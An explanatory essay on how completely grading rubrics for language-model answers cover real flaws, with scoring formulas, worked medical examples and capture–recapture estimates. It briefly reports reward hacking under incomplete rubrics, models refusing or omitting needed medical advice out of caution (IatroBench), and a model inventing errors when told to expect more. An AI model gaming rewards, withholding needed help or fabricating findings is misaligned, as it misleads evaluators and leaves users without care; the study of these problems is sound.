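# Measuring how much of response quality a rubric's criteria cover

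## What it means for a rubric to be complete

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading a piece of work. AI developers use rubrics to grade language models on tasks with no single right answer, such as medical advice or legal analysis. Each criterion is a true-or-false statement about the model's answer, with a weight that sets how many points it is worth. A grader, usually another language model, decides which statements are true, and their points add up to a score. Many rubrics are written for a single prompt. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of about 5,000 health conversations.

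The *completeness* of a rubric is the degree to which its criteria capture everything that makes answers to the prompt better or worse. Answers are scored only on the listed criteria, so an error that no criterion covers does not lower the score. Completeness is hard to measure because it requires identifying what the rubric leaves out.

### From criteria to a score, and from a score to training

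Suppose a parent writes that a four-year-old has had ear pain and a mild fever since last night, and asks what to do. An invented rubric for this prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends a medicine for pain and fever | +6 |
| Explains that many ear infections clear up without antibiotics | +5 |
| Names warning signs that call for a doctor the same day | +7 |
| Avoids medical jargon | +2 |
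| Tells the parent to use antibiotics left over from an earlier illness | −8 |

The *rubric score* is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to finance and law questions this way, following HealthBench. The positive weights above sum to 20. An answer that meets all four positive criteria and doesn't recommend leftover antibiotics scores 1. If it omits the warning signs, it scores 13/20, or 0.65, and if it also recommends leftover antibiotics, it scores 0.25.

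Enough penalties can push $S$ below zero, so evaluators often clip it at zero. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases each pitfall as something the answer avoids, so that no criterion subtracts from the score, and divides by the sum of all the weights. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall removes all the credit the answer earned elsewhere. All these versions score only the written criteria, so in effect they give a weight of zero to every flaw the rubric doesn't mention.

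The same number can serve as a reward in training. Gunjal's group had GPT-4o write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts, then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, against them. For each prompt, the *policy* (the model being trained, called the *base model* before training) wrote 16 responses, and a grader model scored them. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then adjusted the policy's parameters to make responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Only differences in score within the group therefore matter. If two of the 16 responses differ solely in a flaw that no criterion mentions, they earn the same reward, and training does not favor the one without the flaw. If the flawed response happens to meet one more criterion, training favors it despite the flaw. This can lead to *reward hacking*,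 in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the grader the whole rubric at once and had it return a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall. An omission probably matters less here than under the weighted sum, because a grader that rates the answer as a whole may well mark it down for something the rubric never mentions.

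### A perfect score for a dangerous answer

Suppose the answer to the parent explains that most ear infections pass, lists the warning signs in plain words, and suggests "pain or fever medicine, like aspirin". The answer meets every positive criterion, triggers no penalty and scores 1. But in children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver.

The rubric is invented, but the error comes from a real experiment. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had models insert single errors into otherwise unchanged medical answers. In an answer about a child's ear infection, a model replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin". Two clinicians reviewed the edit and both judged that it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The paper opens with a starker case, in which a hundredfold dose error leaves the rubric score indistinguishable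 from the safe answer's.

Adding a sixth criterion, "Recommends aspirin for the child", worth −10, would cut the score in the ear-infection example to 0.5. But the rubric writer would have had to think of aspirin beforehand, along with ibuprofen at the wrong dose or interval and any other mistake a model might make.

### Missing criteria, bad grading and bad weights

A rubric is incomplete when no criterion addresses a flaw, so even a perfect grader would have no criterion to apply to it. A rubric with the aspirin criterion does address the flaw, but its score can still mislead. The grader may read "like aspirin" and fail to apply the penalty, so the answer keeps its perfect score. Or the rubric's author may have set the penalty at −1, so the answer gets 0.95.

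Graders often disagree enough to hide a small gap in the criteria. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models grade the same reports from three AI research systems against the same 931 criteria. The graders agreed on 78.5% of the decisions, which is a Cohen's κ of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's system averaged 0.62 with one grader and 0.77 with the other, even though the rubrics were the same. Agreement between people was not much higher, with a κ of 0.59 for pairs of experts who graded finance and law answers in a study by Akyürek and colleagues.

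In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with votes on which criteria were essential. The votes came from five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so they reflect a model's view of what matters and deserve some caution. In 10 of the 48 rubrics the researchers could score, less essential criteria tended to get more points. The researchers also calculated the score an answer could get if it failed one core criterion and met all the others. The highest such score for each rubric averaged 95% of the total.

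How an author divides up a rubric's criteria affects scores much as weights do. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, took criteria of the form "at least one of the following" from HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians. They split each criterion into separate items that shared its original points, then regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by roughly 8 to 16 points, depending on the answering model and the grader, even though the rubrics covered the same content as before.

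When a criterion is very general, it is hard to tell whether a flaw was missed because the rubric lacks a criterion or because the grader is bad. "The response is medically accurate" nominally covers the aspirin error and every other factual error, but only a grader who knows about Reye's syndrome will mark the answer down for the aspirin. A rubric with the single line "The response has no flaws" is complete on paper but leaves the grader to work out what the flaws are. Farrow and colleagues found that such generic criteria separated original answers from error-injected ones less well than question-specific criteria did, and that results under a generic rubric depended heavily on which model did the grading. Anyone who reports how complete a rubric is should therefore say how they counted its catch-all criteria.

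### What "coverage" refers to

Researchers use the word "coverage" for at least three quantities, and a rubric can do well on one while doing badly on another.

Some papers use "coverage" to mean the share of criteria that a *response* meets. ResearcherBench, the benchmark behind the 931 criteria above, defines its coverage score as the weighted proportion of criteria satisfied, which is the same as the rubric score. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, use a thresholded version, the Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score. Each of their Chinese medical cases has 30 unweighted criteria. An answer that meets fewer than 10 scores 0, and one that meets $s \geq 10$ scores $(s-9)/21$, so meeting 20 criteria gives about 0.52 and meeting all 30 gives 1. The cutoff comes from physician-written answers, which met 10.19 of the 30 criteria on average. Zheng and colleagues say that equal weights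 do not capture how severe an error is, and that the score does not replace a safety audit. Coverage in this sense also cannot measure a rubric's completeness, because deleting the criteria that an answer fails would raise the answer's coverage and make the rubric worse.

Other work measures completeness by how many of the prompt's requirements the rubric checks. Aich and colleagues find "missing criteria" by listing the prompt's requirements and looking for a criterion that addresses each one. Their example is a prompt for a 200-word email with a subject line, paired with a rubric that covers only tone, grammar and spelling. Dixit and Hosseini use a similar definition. Their main model judge flagged 97.7% of HealthBench Professional conversations as missing at least one criterion, and a majority of five model judges flagged 89.1%. But these rubrics average only about two criteria each, and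 a single omission is enough for a flag, so a rubric that checks nine requirements out of ten counts the same as one that checks none. The judges also agreed poorly about which rubrics and criteria had which defects.

This approach finds rubrics that ignore part of the request. The ear-infection rubric would probably pass, because the parent wants to relieve the child's pain and to know whether to see a doctor, and the rubric has criteria for both. Counting safe advice as an implied demand of the prompt would only reintroduce the catch-all criterion.

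From here on, *coverage rate* means the share of flaws, in a stated sample of responses, that at least one criterion would penalize. The *uncaught share* is one minus that. An omission counts as a flaw too, so a missing warning sign and a wrong drug both belong in the tally. If $v_f$ is the severity of flaw $f$, and $c_f$ is 1 when some criterion would penalize it and 0 otherwise, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_f v_f\, c_f}{\sum_f v_f}$$

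and setting every $v_f$ to 1 gives the plain count.

### Why no single number exists

A rubric has no single coverage figure, such as "80% of quality", because the figure depends on how flaws are counted and weighted and on which answers are sampled. Suppose reviewers find ten flaws in a batch of answers to the parent. Nine answers leave out the warning signs, and one recommends aspirin. The five-line rubric penalizes the omission but doesn't mention aspirin, so its coverage rate is 90%. If we count kinds of flaw instead of instances, the rate is 50%. If we weight each instance by severity, with 10 for the aspirin and 1 for each omission, it is 9/19, or 47%. If the answers come from a better model that always lists the warning signs but occasionally suggests aspirin, the same rubric has a coverage rate of 0%.

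The dependence on the sample matters because rubrics catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. Farrow and colleagues report that existing medical rubrics often cover the errors of telling a patient who needs care to wait and recommending treatments that contradict the evidence. Wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds and unwarranted additions are hard to list in advance. The same rubric will therefore look far less complete when tested on responses from a model that errs mostly on doses than on responses from one that errs mostly on urgency.

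Someone also has to decide what counts as a flaw, and experts disagree. In the same study, twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers per pair. The two agreed on whether the planted error could change diagnosis or management in 69.2% of pairs. They agreed on every dosage error but in only 22% of cases of invented evidence. In one such case, a model had attached a fictitious registry analysis to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this was unethical but wouldn't affect the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might lead the patient to consent. If the doctor is right, a rubric with no criterion on fabricated sources has a gap. By the physiotherapist's standard, the citation wouldn't count as a flaw that the rubric missed. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only nine pairs for each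 type of error, but disagreement of this kind is plausible.

### "Collectively exhaustive"

Guidelines for rubric writers routinely require completeness. Akyürek and colleagues told their experts to make criteria "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning that no two overlap and together they cover every aspect of a perfect response. The human-written training rubrics in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) follow the same principle. Gunjal and colleagues list "comprehensive coverage" as an aim, from factual accuracy to style and safety, but give no test for whether a rubric achieves it.

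*Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, sets a more concrete standard by requiring that its criteria together cover the complete ground truth. A rubric author can then check the criteria against a reference answer. But a reference answer records what a good response contains, and a response can go wrong in many more ways than the reference can list.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to offering a stopping rule. Its method has a model repeatedly break broad criteria into finer ones, discards redundant or misdirected proposals, and stops once it has discarded more than 15. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The rule detects when the model has run out of new criteria to propose, which may happen long before the rubric is complete.

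Not every rubric is meant to be complete. *RubricBench* (2026) treats a rubric as a set of core requirements "rather than an exhaustive checklist". Annotators write 2 to 10 items for each rubric without seeing any responses. This guards against tailoring criteria to a favored answer, but the rubric then covers a flaw only if the annotator foresees it from the instruction alone.

In educational testing, content validity means how well a test's items represent the subject, and the field has long had methods for estimating it. The usual check on an AI rubric is narrower. For *PRBench*, independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics, marking each criterion "agree" or "disagree" according to whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They judged the criteria justified 93.9% of the time. The ear-infection rubric could get full marks in the same review, because all five of its criteria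 are reasonable and reviewers are not asked to identify missing ones.

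## Having experts list flaws and counting those no criterion catches

Reviewing a rubric's criteria one by one cannot reveal which criteria are missing, so a direct test has to start from the answers. Experts who have not seen the rubric read a sample of answers and list everything wrong with them. Someone else then checks each flaw against the criteria and calculates the share that no criterion would penalize. The hard part is deciding what counts as a flaw and when a criterion catches it.

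### The procedure

1. Draw responses at random, across many prompts, from the model that the rubric will grade.
2. Recruit at least two experts per response who did not write the rubric and cannot see it. An expert who has read the criteria will tend to look for the flaws they mention.
3. Have each expert, working alone, list every flaw separately, with the faulty passage (or a note that something is missing), a suggested repair and a severity.
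4. Merge duplicates within each response. Two entries describe the same flaw if a single repair would fix both. A mistake that turns up in two responses counts twice.
5. For each flaw, name the criterion that would penalize it, or record that none would.
6. Compute the uncaught share:

$$U = \frac{\sum_f v_f\,(1-c_f)}{\sum_f v_f}$$

As in the coverage rate, $v_f$ is a flaw's severity and $c_f$ indicates whether a criterion catches it. Without severity weights, $U$ is the fraction of distinct flaws that no criterion catches.

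The sample should include varied answers, because some gaps only show up when answers differ. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives the example of three attempts at a spreadsheet task that all put the right totals in a new column. One uses live formulas and another pastes in fixed values, which will go out of date when the data change. No criterion checks for this difference, so the two attempts tie.

The flaws experts list can depend on whether they work unaided or with a list of error types. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) identified 20 error patterns in 68 answers to questions about scientific papers. Ten other scientists then judged answers about papers they had written. Unaided, they noticed problems of correctness and completeness, and the list of patterns seemed to help them spot subtle fabrications and citation errors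 they had overlooked. It therefore makes sense for experts to work unaided first and then use a list of error types, provided the list doesn't come from the rubric.

The experts should also describe each flaw specifically, because a matcher could pair a vague one like "lacks detail" with almost any criterion on thoroughness. In one of Martin-Boyle's cases, a model described the testing of a microphone array without mentioning the main test. A model developer coded the answer as lacking detail, while the domain expert named the missing test and explained that most of the lessons came from it. The expert's description would match only a criterion about that test.

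If language models help list flaws, the prompt should not mention how many to expect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models passages with known grammatical errors and told them to expect either two too few or two too many. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the high number than when given the low one, while the two Gemini models' counts barely changed. When told to expect six errors in a passage with four, GPT-4o gave one valid correction and made up five others.

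*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to weight errors by severity in machine translation, in which a major error counts 5 and a minor one counts 1. A major error might change the meaning, and a minor one might be a slip of grammar.

### Eighty flaws in forty responses

Suppose two experts read 40 responses. Expert A lists 60 flaws, expert B lists 50, and 30 flaws are on both lists, which makes 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 distinct flaws. The rubric's criteria catch 52 of them and miss 28, or 35%. The 80 doesn't include flaws that neither expert found, and estimating their number takes a separate calculation.

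The 95% Wilson interval is about 25% to 46%, assuming the 80 flaws are independent. They probably aren't, because a confused answer often contains several related mistakes, which the rubric tends to catch or miss together.

The usual correction divides the number of flaws by a design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between flaws in the same response and $m$ is the average number of flaws per response, with each response weighted by its number of flaws. Suppose 10 of the responses have five flaws each and the other 30 have one each. Then $m$ is (50 × 5 + 30 × 1)/80 = 3.5. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the design effect is 2, so the 80 flaws give only as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 22% to 50%.

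In practice it is easier to resample whole responses many times, with all their flaws, and see how much the uncaught share varies. Farrow and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap of this kind for their clinicians' reviews of planted errors. In 80.3% of reviews, with an interval of 75.2% to 85.5%, the clinicians judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. If several responses answer the same prompt, they share a rubric, so resampling prompts is safer.

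Weighting flaws by severity can raise or lower the uncaught share, which is 28/80, or 35%, without weights. Suppose 20 of the 80 flaws are major and 60 are minor, with weights of 5 and 1, for a total weight of 160. If only 4 of the 28 uncaught flaws are major, the weighted share is 44/160, or 27.5%. If 12 are major, it is 76/160, or 47.5%. I would want to see both the weighted and unweighted shares before deciding whether to trust a rubric.

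### When a criterion catches a flaw

If the matcher only checks whether a criterion is on the same subject as the flaw, almost every flaw will match one. A stricter test is to pick one criterion and ask whether fixing the flaw would change a competent grader's verdict on it. In the ear-infection example, the fix replaces aspirin with ibuprofen. The answer recommends a medicine for pain and fever both before and after, so the verdict on the pain-medicine criterion doesn't change. The verdicts on the other four criteria don't change either, so the flaw counts as uncaught.

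*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in an automated system for writing rubrics. A model checks whether the rubric covers each requirement in the prompt. It may count a requirement as covered only if it can cite a criterion that a response would fail for violating that requirement alone.

The words "that requirement alone" matter when an answer has several flaws. Suppose a criterion asks for both a dose and a maximum number of days, and the answer gives neither. Adding only one of them doesn't change the verdict, so a literal reading of the repair test would leave both flaws uncaught. The matcher should instead assume that every other flaw has been repaired and check whether the remaining flaw would still make the answer fail the criterion.

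The verdict also has to change in the right direction. At one stage, Tkachenko's system added a criterion against stating with certainty that a patient was or wasn't having anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. One answer plainly told the user that the symptoms were anaphylaxis, and failed. Another said they "could be", and passed, although the physicians' own rubric gave it a lower score overall. If an expert had listed that hedge as a flaw, repairing it would have cost the answer points. Flaws like this are uncaught, and they deserve a separate note because training on the rubric would encourage them. (The system later removed the criterion.)

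#### Partial matches

When a criterion matches only part of a flaw, splitting the flaw often resolves the partial match. For example, if a prompt asks for a comparison on cost and speed, the answer compares neither, and the rubric mentions only cost, then the missing cost comparison and the missing speed comparison count as two flaws, and the rubric catches only the first.

Other partial matches come from ambiguous wording. One criterion in the *RubricCraft* example checks whether an attempt modifies a second sheet but doesn't specify whether restyling a header counts, so the verdict depends on the grader. It seems best to treat such flaws as uncaught in the main figure and report the alternative next to it. If 6 of the 28 uncaught flaws were of this sort, the uncaught share would be 28/80 (35%) on the strict count and 22/80 (27.5%) on the lenient one.

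#### Vague criteria

A catch-all criterion such as "is accurate" passes the repair test for every factual error, even though finding the error depends entirely on the grader's own knowledge.

Some evidence suggests that vague criteria do little to separate good responses from bad ones. *RubricEval* (2026) reports that most model graders do poorly on several types of criterion that lack a clear test, such as general quality requirements and whether the response completes the task. Farrow's group took detailed medical rubrics and removed the criteria that check specific facts. Among the hardest pairs of correct and false answers, the share with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

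Tkachenko and colleagues give generic criteria no credit, and the main figure should probably do the same. A second figure can include full credit for them. The two figures may differ widely. If 18 of the 28 uncaught flaws were factual errors and every rubric had a generic criterion for accuracy, the uncaught share would fall from 35% to 12.5% (10 of 80). That difference is larger than the sampling error in the example.

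#### Omissions

Experts can always think of something else an answer might have included, so they need a rule for what counts as an omission. Ignoring omissions would be a serious mistake, at least in medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases in which a doctor asks a specialist for advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. To keep the list of possible omissions finite, Wu's team compiled 4,249 possible actions for the cases and collected 12,747 expert ratings of how appropriate they were. An answer has an omission if it leaves out an action the specialists rated appropriate.

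When experts list flaws freely, the instructions have to limit what counts as a flaw. Tkachenko's reviewer model must leave an omission off its list if the answer is still correct without the missing item and the item concerns something the user never raised. Under this rule, the list for the parent who asked what to do about an earache should include missing warning signs but not missing advice about flying with an ear infection.

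A rubric can have a criterion for omissions and still miss them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses medical scenarios in which a model's caution conflicts with what the patient needs. In one, a user has ten days of alprazolam left, cannot find anyone to prescribe more, and asks how to taper off it safely. The rubric rates harmful omissions from 0 (best) to 4, but a refusal that points the user to help they can act on scores at most 1. A second model, following a more detailed protocol written by a physician, found harmful omissions in 551 responses. The main grader gave 477 of these (86.6%) a zero. Two physicians who applied the same rubric agreed with the main grader about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so Gringras blames the rubric. By the repair test, the rubric does not catch the omissions in those 477 responses, because adding the missing advice cannot improve a perfect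 score.

#### Matters of taste

Some entries on an expert's list will reflect the expert's preferences rather than flaws in the response. Tkachenko's reviewer model must leave out style, tone, formatting and pure preference unless the task calls for them. For some prompts, this rule can exclude real flaws of style, such as medical jargon in an answer to a parent.

An alternative is to show each flaw that only one expert listed to another expert, who also hasn't seen the rubric, and ask whether fixing it would make the answer better for this user. If not, the flaw goes into a separate count. The experts should settle this before anyone matches flaws to criteria, because once they know that no criterion catches a flaw, it is tempting to dismiss it as a matter of taste.

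### Why the rubric's author should not do the matching

The rubric's author knows what each criterion was supposed to cover, and is likely to see a match with any flaw they had in mind but never wrote down. A grader has only the wording. In Tkachenko's setup, the grader sees one criterion and the response, without the prompt. Whoever matches flaws to criteria should also rely only on the wording, which is hard for the author, who has an interest in a low share of uncaught flaws.

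Similarly, Tkachenko and colleagues write that current models cannot properly judge rubrics they generated. This is part of why the system relies on outside signals and has a reviewer that never sees the rubric.

When a study compares two rubrics, the matcher shouldn't know which is which. *C2* (2026), which presents a method for training models to write rubrics, took this precaution. The researchers labeled 80 rubrics from the original model and 80 from the trained one without knowing the source, and found key constraints missing from 21.3% of the original model's rubrics and 10.0% of the trained model's. However, they decided for themselves which constraints were key, without an independent list of flaws.

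### How well experts agree when they mark errors

The best evidence comes from machine translation. Professionals there have for years used a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) to mark every error in a text with its type and severity, and they don't agree very well with each other.

Kocmi and colleagues compared the errors that two groups of MQM annotators marked in the same English–German translations. About 50% of the errors overlapped, even though one shared character was enough to count as an overlap, and only 24% overlapped with the same severity. The first group marked 3.37 errors per segment and the second marked 0.53, a difference the researchers attribute mainly to the choice of annotators. The first group's marks covered 89% of the second group's, but the second group's covered only 32% of the first's, so a study that recruited only the second group would have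 missed most of the errors the first group marked.

Individual annotators are not consistent either. When the same annotators repeated the task two months later, only about 29% of the errors overlapped. Annotators agree more often on serious errors. When one MQM group marked a major error in a segment, the other group marked some error there 63% of the time, compared with 44% for minor errors.

*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) found somewhat better agreement after two rounds of annotation, with a segment-level Cohen's κ of 0.26 to 0.54 across four translation directions. It attributes low agreement on MQM partly to disputes about where an error begins and ends and which category it belongs to. Neither dispute matters much for listing flaws, where two experts only need to have noticed the same problem. But translators have a source text to check against, and a doctor reading a model's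 advice usually has no equivalent, so it is hard to say whether experts listing flaws would agree more or less than translators do. The overlap in the 80-flaw example, where B finds half of A's flaws and A finds 60% of B's, is at least plausible.

Do experts disagree because they miss errors or because they mark things that aren't errors? Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators completed lists of errors to revise:

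| List under review | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| A colleague's | 21–25% | 55–59% |

The percentages are relative to the number of errors on the original list, and the ranges span two language pairs. Most of the change came from errors missed the first time. Agreement between separate groups of translators also rose after the revisions. It would therefore help if each expert reviewed their own list again and then, once the original lists are saved, their colleague's.

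The deletions can also change the uncaught share. In the example, 50 of the 80 flaws are on only one list. Suppose a review deletes 10 of these. If no criterion had caught any of the 10, the uncaught share falls to 18/70, or 26%. If criteria had caught all 10, it rises to 28/70, or 40%.

Riley's team also inserted random false errors into some lists. Reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer left 79%. Matchers might accept a colleague's table of matches just as readily, so a second matcher should start from a blank table.

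### The nearest attempts

No published study seems to have run the whole procedure on expert-written rubrics. One reason may be that datasets with both expert comments and reference rubrics are particularly scarce, as Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) note in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*. They developed a way to learn rubrics from experts' comments on drafts, and for some tests they created the comments from existing rubrics, including HealthBench's. This suits their purpose, but comments created from a rubric's criteria cannot show what the rubric lacks.

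Tkachenko's system comes closest in form, with models in every role. One model writes a poor answer that still meets all the criteria. A reviewer that sees only the task and the answer lists its defects, and a further step turns any defects the criteria miss into new criteria. The system then does the same with an answer meant to be excellent. For a question about getting lidocaine, a local anesthetic, in a Nigerian village, the system added a criterion on the difference between gels sold in pharmacies and injections that need a trained provider.

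In the first round of refinement, these two steps lengthened the average rubric from 24.6 criteria to 31.0. The rank correlation with scores from expert-written rubrics rose from 0.362 to 0.395, so at least some of the new criteria captured things experts care about. But the paper doesn't report the share of flaws that no criterion caught, and a share measured on deliberately poor answers would be little guide to the share in ordinary ones.

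The best example of experts finding flaws in ordinary answers is small. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, has a model grade answers from 1 to 5 on factuality, completeness and safety. Three experts rescored 50 of the answers on the same scales and could add notes on anything they noticed, without a list of error types to choose from. They wrote 53 notes on 37 answers. The notes were optional, so these counts are minimums. The experts knew the three scales when they wrote the notes, and two of them had helped write the reference answers.

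In 6 of the 50 answers, the experts found violations of the standard format for a nutrition diagnosis, which states a problem, its cause and its signs or symptoms. Most often, the model had taken the "S", for signs or symptoms, to mean "solution". None of the benchmark's metrics detected this. In another 5 cases, the experts flagged unsupported additions that the grader's hallucination label had missed, including a trend of weight loss in a patient whose record had no weight history. The grader gave these answers 4 for factuality and 5 for safety. Whether the invented weight loss counts as uncaught depends on the rule for vague criteria. The rubric includes a factuality criterion, but the grader compared the answer with a reference answer and could not detect that the patient's record didn't support the claim.

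## Estimating the flaws the experts also missed

The uncaught share of 35% in the worked example (28 of 80 flaws) includes only flaws that at least one expert noticed. Experiments with planted errors suggest that both experts could have missed many more.

Much of the evidence comes from journal peer review. In one trial, researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The average reviewer found about 2.6 to 3 of the nine, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, and nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. *The Peer Review Process* reports that when Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper in 1998, no reviewer spotted more than five. Reviewers also miss natural errors, which could be easier to spot than planted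 ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies already in a group of randomized trials.

A reviewer who finds 30% of the flaws misses 70%, so two such reviewers working independently would together miss 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Experts whose only job is to list flaws should do better than journal reviewers, who also have to judge whether a paper is worth publishing, but they probably still miss more than a few.

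Adding reviewers helps find more flaws, but they can all miss the same ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. For each of the seven they missed, Litvak had deleted something from a paper, such as its preregistration statement. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

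### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch. In a method called capture–recapture, they catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

For flaws, expert A's list is the first catch and expert B's is the second. Suppose the responses contain $N$ flaws. A finds $n_1$ of them, B finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists. If B is just as likely to find a flaw that A found as one that A missed, B should find the same fraction of A's flaws as of all flaws:

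$$\frac{m}{n_1} \approx \frac{n_2}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In the example, A listed 60 flaws, B listed 50, and 30 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B's 50 flaws should be about half of the total. The estimated total is therefore 100 flaws, including 20 that both experts missed.

The formula fails when the lists share nothing, and it tends to give too high a total when they share little. Chapman's small-sample version fixes most of this:

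$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

It gives 99 for the example.

Software engineers adopted the idea in the 1970s. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to Mills and Basin. Mills proposed in 1972 to plant defects in a program and count how many a tester found, while Basin compared the lists of two testers in 1973. In 1992, Eick and colleagues brought the idea to software inspections, in which several people read the same document for defects. Nobody knew how many defects the documents in their 13 review sessions really contained, so the best check available was to ask the inspectors, who found the estimates plausible.

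### Splitting the 80 flaws

If the 20 missing flaws resembled the 80 known ones, the uncaught share would stay at 35%. To check this, we can split the lists by whether a criterion catches the flaw and estimate each total separately:

| | On A's list | On B's list | On both | Distinct flaws found | Estimated total (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some criterion catches it | 42 | 36 | 26 | 52 | 58 |
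| No criterion catches it | 18 | 14 | 4 | 28 | 56 |

B found 26 of A's 42 caught flaws (62%) but only 4 of A's 18 uncaught ones (22%). The small overlap in uncaught flaws suggests that both experts missed many others. Together, they seem to have found about nine-tenths of the caught flaws but only half of the uncaught ones. The estimated uncaught share is now 56 out of 114, or about 49%.

This pattern is plausible because rubric writers and reviewers have much the same knowledge. A flaw that is hard to notice may never occur to the rubric's writer, and the reviewers may overlook it too. If so, the share of found flaws that the rubric misses will be lower than the share of all flaws that it misses, and the rubric will look more complete than it is.

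However, the estimate of 56 rests on only four shared flaws. If one of the four matches were really two different flaws, the estimate would rise to 70 and the uncaught share to 55%. With one more match, the estimate would fall to about 47 and the uncaught share to about 45%.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the standard formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat N) = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}$$

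For the uncaught flaws, this gives a standard error of about 16 and a 95% interval of 24 to 88. The lower end is impossible because the experts found 28 such flaws, so the bell-curve approximation is poor here. If the uncaught total is between 28 and 88 and the caught total is 58, the uncaught share is between 33% and 60%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the caught total is also uncertain and flaws in the same response tend to occur together.

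*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) found in simulations that Chapman's estimate also tends to be too low when the expected overlap is very small. This hardly matters with 56 uncaught flaws. But if there were 200, lists of 18 and 14 would share only about one flaw on average, and the estimate would usually be far too low.

The method can work on small counts when the two lists suit it. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) used two incomplete records of an AI agent's actions as the lists to estimate the total number of actions. A plain Chapman interval contained the true number in 250 of 277 runs, and the median error was 4 actions. Intervals from the study's main estimator contained the true number more often but were wider.

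### Experts who think alike, or look for different things

The derivation assumes that whether A finds a flaw doesn't change the chance that B finds it. But two doctors with the same training will tend to notice and overlook the same problems, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimated total is too low. Letting the experts talk to each other has the same effect.

The size of the error depends on how strongly their detections are correlated. If each expert finds a share $p$ of the flaws and the correlation is $r$, then the Lincoln–Petersen estimate comes to about

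$$\frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}$$

of the true total. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of AI reviewers that looked for the same planted errors in astrophysics papers. For two reviewers who each find half the flaws, correlations in that range would make the estimate 17% to 35% too low.

Using more models does not necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, had two AI judges look for wrong labels in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The judges put the share of wrong labels at 4.0%, while a person who labeled the images without seeing the original labels put it at 10%. A flaw that two models both overlook is on neither list, so the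 overlap between their lists does not reveal it.

Experts who look for different things cause the opposite error. If one checks drug doses and the other checks whether a parent could understand the answer, their lists will barely overlap even if each finds every flaw in their own area, and the estimated total will be far too high. A human and a model might differ in this way. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and a pool of AI reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs of the same papers.

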